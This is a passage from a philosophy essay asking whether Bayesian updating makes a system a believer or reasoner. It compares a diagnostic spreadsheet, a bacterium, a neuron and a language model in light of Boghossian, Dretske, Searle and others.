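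Language models make this harder to judge, because a fact can be well connected in one setting and isolated in another. Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, discusses 2024 experiments in which Berglund and co-authors trained models on facts linking a name to a description. The models often failed when a question reversed the order, but they did better if the fact was in the prompt. For those models, a fact in the prompt was closer to what Stich means by a belief than the same fact learned in training.

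### Taking evidence to support a conclusion

One belief can also cause another without any reasoning. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, imagines someone with depression who, when they think that they are having fun, often goes on to think about how much suffering there is in the world. The first thought directly causes the second, but the person hasn't inferred anything, because they don't regard their fun as a reason to believe in the suffering. Boghossian therefore proposes the Taking Condition, under which a person infers a conclusion only if they take the premises to support it and draw it because of that.

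The spreadsheet does contain a measure of support, since the likelihoods in A2 and A3 make a positive result ten times as probable in a patient with the disease as in one without it. But if the user accidentally swapped the two numbers, the sheet would count every positive result as evidence of health, and no part of it could detect the mistake.

The main objection to the condition goes back to Lewis Carroll. Suppose someone knows that it rained last night, and that if it rained, the streets are wet. They infer that the streets are wet. According to Boghossian, they must also take these two premises to support the conclusion. If that is a further belief, it looks like a third premise, and they must take all three premises to support the conclusion. This adds a fourth premise, and so on, so nobody could finish an inference.

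Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, replies that nobody has to infer that the premises support the conclusion, because in basic cases people simply see that they do. He also thinks people can act on this without a further inference. For example, a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to the left just hits one when it does. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, answers that the player does make an unconscious inference, because the player needs to combine the intention with the belief that the ball is coming to the left. If Smithies is right, the example doesn't stop the regress.

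Smithies also argues that the condition is too demanding. A toddler who hears the front door open and says "Dada!" knows who is home, and a dog that fetches its ball at the same moment probably knows too. Both seem to have inferred it, but probably neither has the concept of one claim supporting another. Wright (2012) also concludes that we should drop the condition.

Boghossian accepts that animals, machines and the visual system don't make inferences in his sense. He is interested in reasoning for which we can hold the reasoner responsible, and when a machine reasons badly we blame its designers or users. Smithies replies that we don't hold toddlers responsible for their actions either, but they still act for reasons.

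Boghossian's 2012 paper also quotes Philip Pettit, who argued that robots can't reason because they can't ask whether claims are consistent and then let the answer guide what they believe. That is no longer a good reason to exclude every machine, because a language model that writes out its working can write the question of whether two claims conflict, answer it, and use the answer in its next step. It is less clear whether this amounts to taking the premises to support the conclusion, since the written steps may not show how the model reached its answer.

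### Functions and borrowed meaning

So far we have assumed that the states are about something. Dennett and Haugeland (1987) point out in *Intentionality* that a belief can be about things such as icebergs, which are not themselves about anything. The counters showed that a machine's inner workings may not determine what its states are about.

Supporters of teleosemantics, such as Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske, hold that what a state is about depends on what natural selection or learning shaped it to do. This explains how a state can be wrong. When a frog snaps at a small pellet, a state that evolved to help the frog catch flies has responded to something else.

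Dretske used bacteria to show how hard it can be to say exactly what a state is about. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, these guide them towards magnetic north and therefore downwards, away from oxygen-rich water, which harms them. Someone holding a bar magnet can lead them up to the surface. We could say that the bacteria's magnets then wrongly indicated where the safe water was, or that they correctly indicated the direction of the magnetic field, which the bar magnet had changed. Evolution favoured the magnets because following the field normally led to safe water, so evolutionary history alone may not settle which of the two they indicate.

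Bennett thinks beliefs and evolution are somehow linked, but he denies that we need facts about an animal's evolution to say what it believes. He thinks we should judge by how the animal would behave in different surroundings. People attributed beliefs to animals for centuries before anyone had a theory of evolution, but a supporter of teleosemantics can reply that people also recognised water long before they knew its chemistry. Donald Davidson imagined a harder case for teleosemantics, in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical copy of a person. The copy has no history of selection or learning, so teleosemantics seems to imply that it has no beliefs, even though it would talk and act just as the person would.

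A language model does have a history, since training kept the internal changes that improved its predictions of text. Tracking facts about a patient can be a good way to predict what someone will write about that patient, and further training often rewards models for solving problems as well. As with the bacteria, whether the model's states are only about text depends on how we describe what training favoured.

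John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program isn't enough for understanding. In his thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written questions in Chinese by following English instructions for matching symbols. The answers are perfect, but the person understands none of them. Searle concluded that a computer's symbols have meaning only because people interpret them.

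Critics reply that the person is only one part of the system, and that the whole room might understand Chinese, just as a brain can understand things that no single neuron does. Searle answered that the person could memorise the instructions and leave the room, and would still not understand Chinese. His critics think the memorised program might still understand Chinese even if the person running it didn't, much as a computer can run a program that differs from its operating system.

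The spreadsheet fits Searle's description well, because the doctor decided what A4 means. It is less obvious that the states inside a language model get their meaning from people in this way. Nobody decided which pattern of activity would stand for a preference for cheap flights. Tsvilodub and colleagues had to search for it, and when they altered it in one of their models, the recommendations usually changed as they should. This state got its role from training, even though the model's words come from people. Searle would still deny that the model understands anything, since his argument applies to every program, however it was made.

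### Where the hypotheses come from

Wu's main argument is that updating can't explain how a system came to have hypotheses. Bayes' rule only moves probability among hypotheses the system already has. Wu uses an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which someone looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight and revises the probabilities that it is green, blue or violet. An updating rule can describe how these probabilities should affect the person's other opinions, but it can't explain how the person learned what green is.

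Suppose a patient takes the test 20 times and gets ten positive and ten negative results. The spreadsheet gives a 2.5% probability of disease, which is correct if the two hypotheses the user entered are the only possibilities. But this split would occur only about six times in a million if the patient were ill, and less than three times in a million if the patient were healthy. A doctor would suspect that the test was broken or that the laboratory had mixed up the samples. Neither hypothesis is in the spreadsheet, and further updating will never add one.

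Wu also distinguishes having a posterior from using it. Suppose two devices operate a lamp whose switch may work backwards. After one trial, both correctly report with certainty that it does. One device then starts pushing the switch the opposite way, while the other keeps pushing it the same way and leaves the lamp off. Their probabilities have matched at every step, so the probabilities alone can't explain why only one device turns the lamp on. Even using a posterior may not be enough for belief, since a scientist can make predictions from a theory she thinks is false.

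Some Bayesian models seem to acquire new concepts. Noah Goodman, Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum described one in 2011 that starts with a meaningless symbol. As the model learns causal laws, with help from simple perceptual cues, the symbol comes to play the role of an intervention, an action that changes something from outside. Wu accepts that this is real learning, but credits it to the cues and the model's other resources as well as to the updating. That seems fair, but the conclusion is modest, because many Bayesians would agree that updating depends on other resources.

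Wu also defends a more controversial idea from David Hume. When people have seen one kind of event follow another many times, they feel their minds move from the first to the second, and Hume thought their idea of a necessary connection comes from this feeling. One can accept Wu's argument about updating without accepting Hume's account of causation. Wu leaves open whether a language model has any such feeling. A model that learns only from text depends on people's reports, and how often people mention something may be a poor guide to how often it happens. But Wu doesn't think this prevents such a model from knowing about causes.

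### The proposals applied

The table applies these proposals to the spreadsheet, *E. coli*, a neuron that works as Deneve suggests, and a capable language model. "Disputed" marks verdicts that depend on an unsettled question.

| What the proposal requires | Spreadsheet | Bacterium | Neuron | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating it as a believer predicts things that simpler descriptions miss | No: the formula is simpler | Disputed: a simple rule about tumbling may do as well | Disputed: an ordinary neuron model may do as well | Yes, for strong models: one number predicts many decisions |
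| The process is more than looking up an answer | Yes: it calculates | Yes: its chemistry combines evidence over time | Yes: its voltage adds up inputs | Yes, for new problems: it can't have stored every answer |
| The state can combine with many other beliefs and desires | No: one other row uses it | No: it affects little besides swimming | No: it affects one cell's spikes | Disputed: facts in a prompt may be better connected than facts from training |
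| It takes the evidence to support the conclusion | No: it can't notice swapped likelihoods | No: it has no concept of support | No: it has no concept of support | Disputed: it can write that a conclusion follows |
| Selection or learning gave the state its function | No: its designer and user did | Yes, but its exact content is disputed | Yes, but its exact content is disputed | Disputed: the function may concern text or the world |
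| Its meaning doesn't depend on an outside interpreter | No: the doctor supplies it | Disputed: it has no user, but may have no real meaning either | Disputed: the meaning may belong only to the whole person | Disputed: nobody labelled its inner states, but Searle's argument covers all programs |
| It acquired its own hypotheses | No: the user typed them in | No: evolution supplied them | Disputed: learning may change what its inputs signal | Disputed: it learned them, but from other people's reports |

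The spreadsheet passes only one test, the one that Block's machine fails. It fails the others for different reasons, so no single addition would make it pass them all. For instance, connecting it to a laboratory analyser would not give it new hypotheses.

Researchers could settle some disputes about language models by experiment. For example, they could teach a model a new fact in training and test how many unrelated problems it then uses the fact to solve. But no such result would persuade Searle, because his argument doesn't depend on how well the model performs.

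### Does cognition come in degrees?

Whether a system has beliefs may be a matter of degree. Dennett describes how a thermostat could gradually come to have beliefs about heat. An ordinary thermostat hardly has any, because the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it differently. He imagines giving it an eye that can see people shivering, enough geography to conclude that it is probably cold in Winnipeg in December, and the ability to choose and buy its own fuel. With each addition, the device could do fewer other jobs without being rebuilt, and it becomes more reasonable to say that its states are about the temperature of the room.

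The spreadsheet is near the start of this process because the same calculation works equally well for diseases, cracked parts and dye. A doctor's belief that a patient is ill has too many connections to other things to be reinterpreted as a belief about dye.

If cognition comes in degrees, the spreadsheet might reason to a very small degree, in which case it would not be a counterexample to the claim that updating is reasoning. Rapaport took a similar view of calculators. But this gives little support to the argument that language models reason because they update, since it would show only that a model has at least as much cognition as a spreadsheet. Anyone arguing that a model has more would have to point to something other than updating.

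There may also be no single scale of cognition. The spreadsheet follows Bayes' rule more accurately than most doctors but can do nothing else, while *E. coli* finds its own food despite losing about 99% of the available information in shallow gradients. We can't say which has more cognition without deciding how much accuracy matters compared with independence.

A property that comes in degrees can still be completely absent. Wealth comes in degrees, for example, but someone who has only debts has none. Bennett thinks the case for attributing beliefs can be stronger or weaker, but that there is no case at all for attributing them to some things.

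A part of something isn't always a small version of it. A brick is part of a building, but it isn't a small building in the way a shed is. Similarly, a neuron may contribute to a person's reasoning without doing any reasoning of its own. A bacterium is more like the shed, because it senses its surroundings and acts on them by itself.

### Consciousness and moral status

A system could perhaps meet every condition in the table and still feel nothing. *The Mental Lives of Zombies* asks whether a creature with no capacity for consciousness could have beliefs and reason. If it could, we might establish that a language model has beliefs without learning whether it is conscious. But if beliefs must be accessible to consciousness, as Stich thinks our ordinary concept requires, we can't be sure that a model has beliefs until we know whether it is conscious.

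If the spreadsheet feels nothing, then following Bayes' rule is not enough for consciousness. Someone could reply that the spreadsheet does feel something, just as someone could reply to Sheredos that algae have experiences. But it is hard to see what the spreadsheet would feel. Its numbers could be about a disease or about dye, and a doctor's choice of label can't plausibly change how it feels. And if feelings came with every consistent Bayesian interpretation, the paper strip that records every test result would feel sure both that the patient was ill and that the patient was healthy.

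Similar points apply to moral status, which a being has if it matters morally for its own sake. Many philosophers think this requires the ability to feel pleasure or pain. Others think it is enough that things can go well or badly for the being. A system can update by Bayes' rule without meeting either condition. Deleting the spreadsheet wouldn't harm it, though it might harm a patient. A bacterium can starve, so things can go badly for it in some sense, but that would be true even if it found food without inferring anything.

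Consciousness might still require some kind of updating together with other things that a spreadsheet lacks, just as most fires need oxygen even though oxygen alone doesn't start one. The simple cases give us no evidence against this possibility.

Updating could also affect what a conscious being feels, even if it plays no part in making the being conscious. In the weight illusion that Rescorla discusses, for example, an inference about density may make the smaller object feel heavier. A robot could make the same inference without feeling any weight.

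This can matter morally too. Suppose an animal learns that a sound means pain is coming. If it can feel fear, it may start to suffer as soon as it hears the sound, while an animal that couldn't make the inference would suffer only from the pain.
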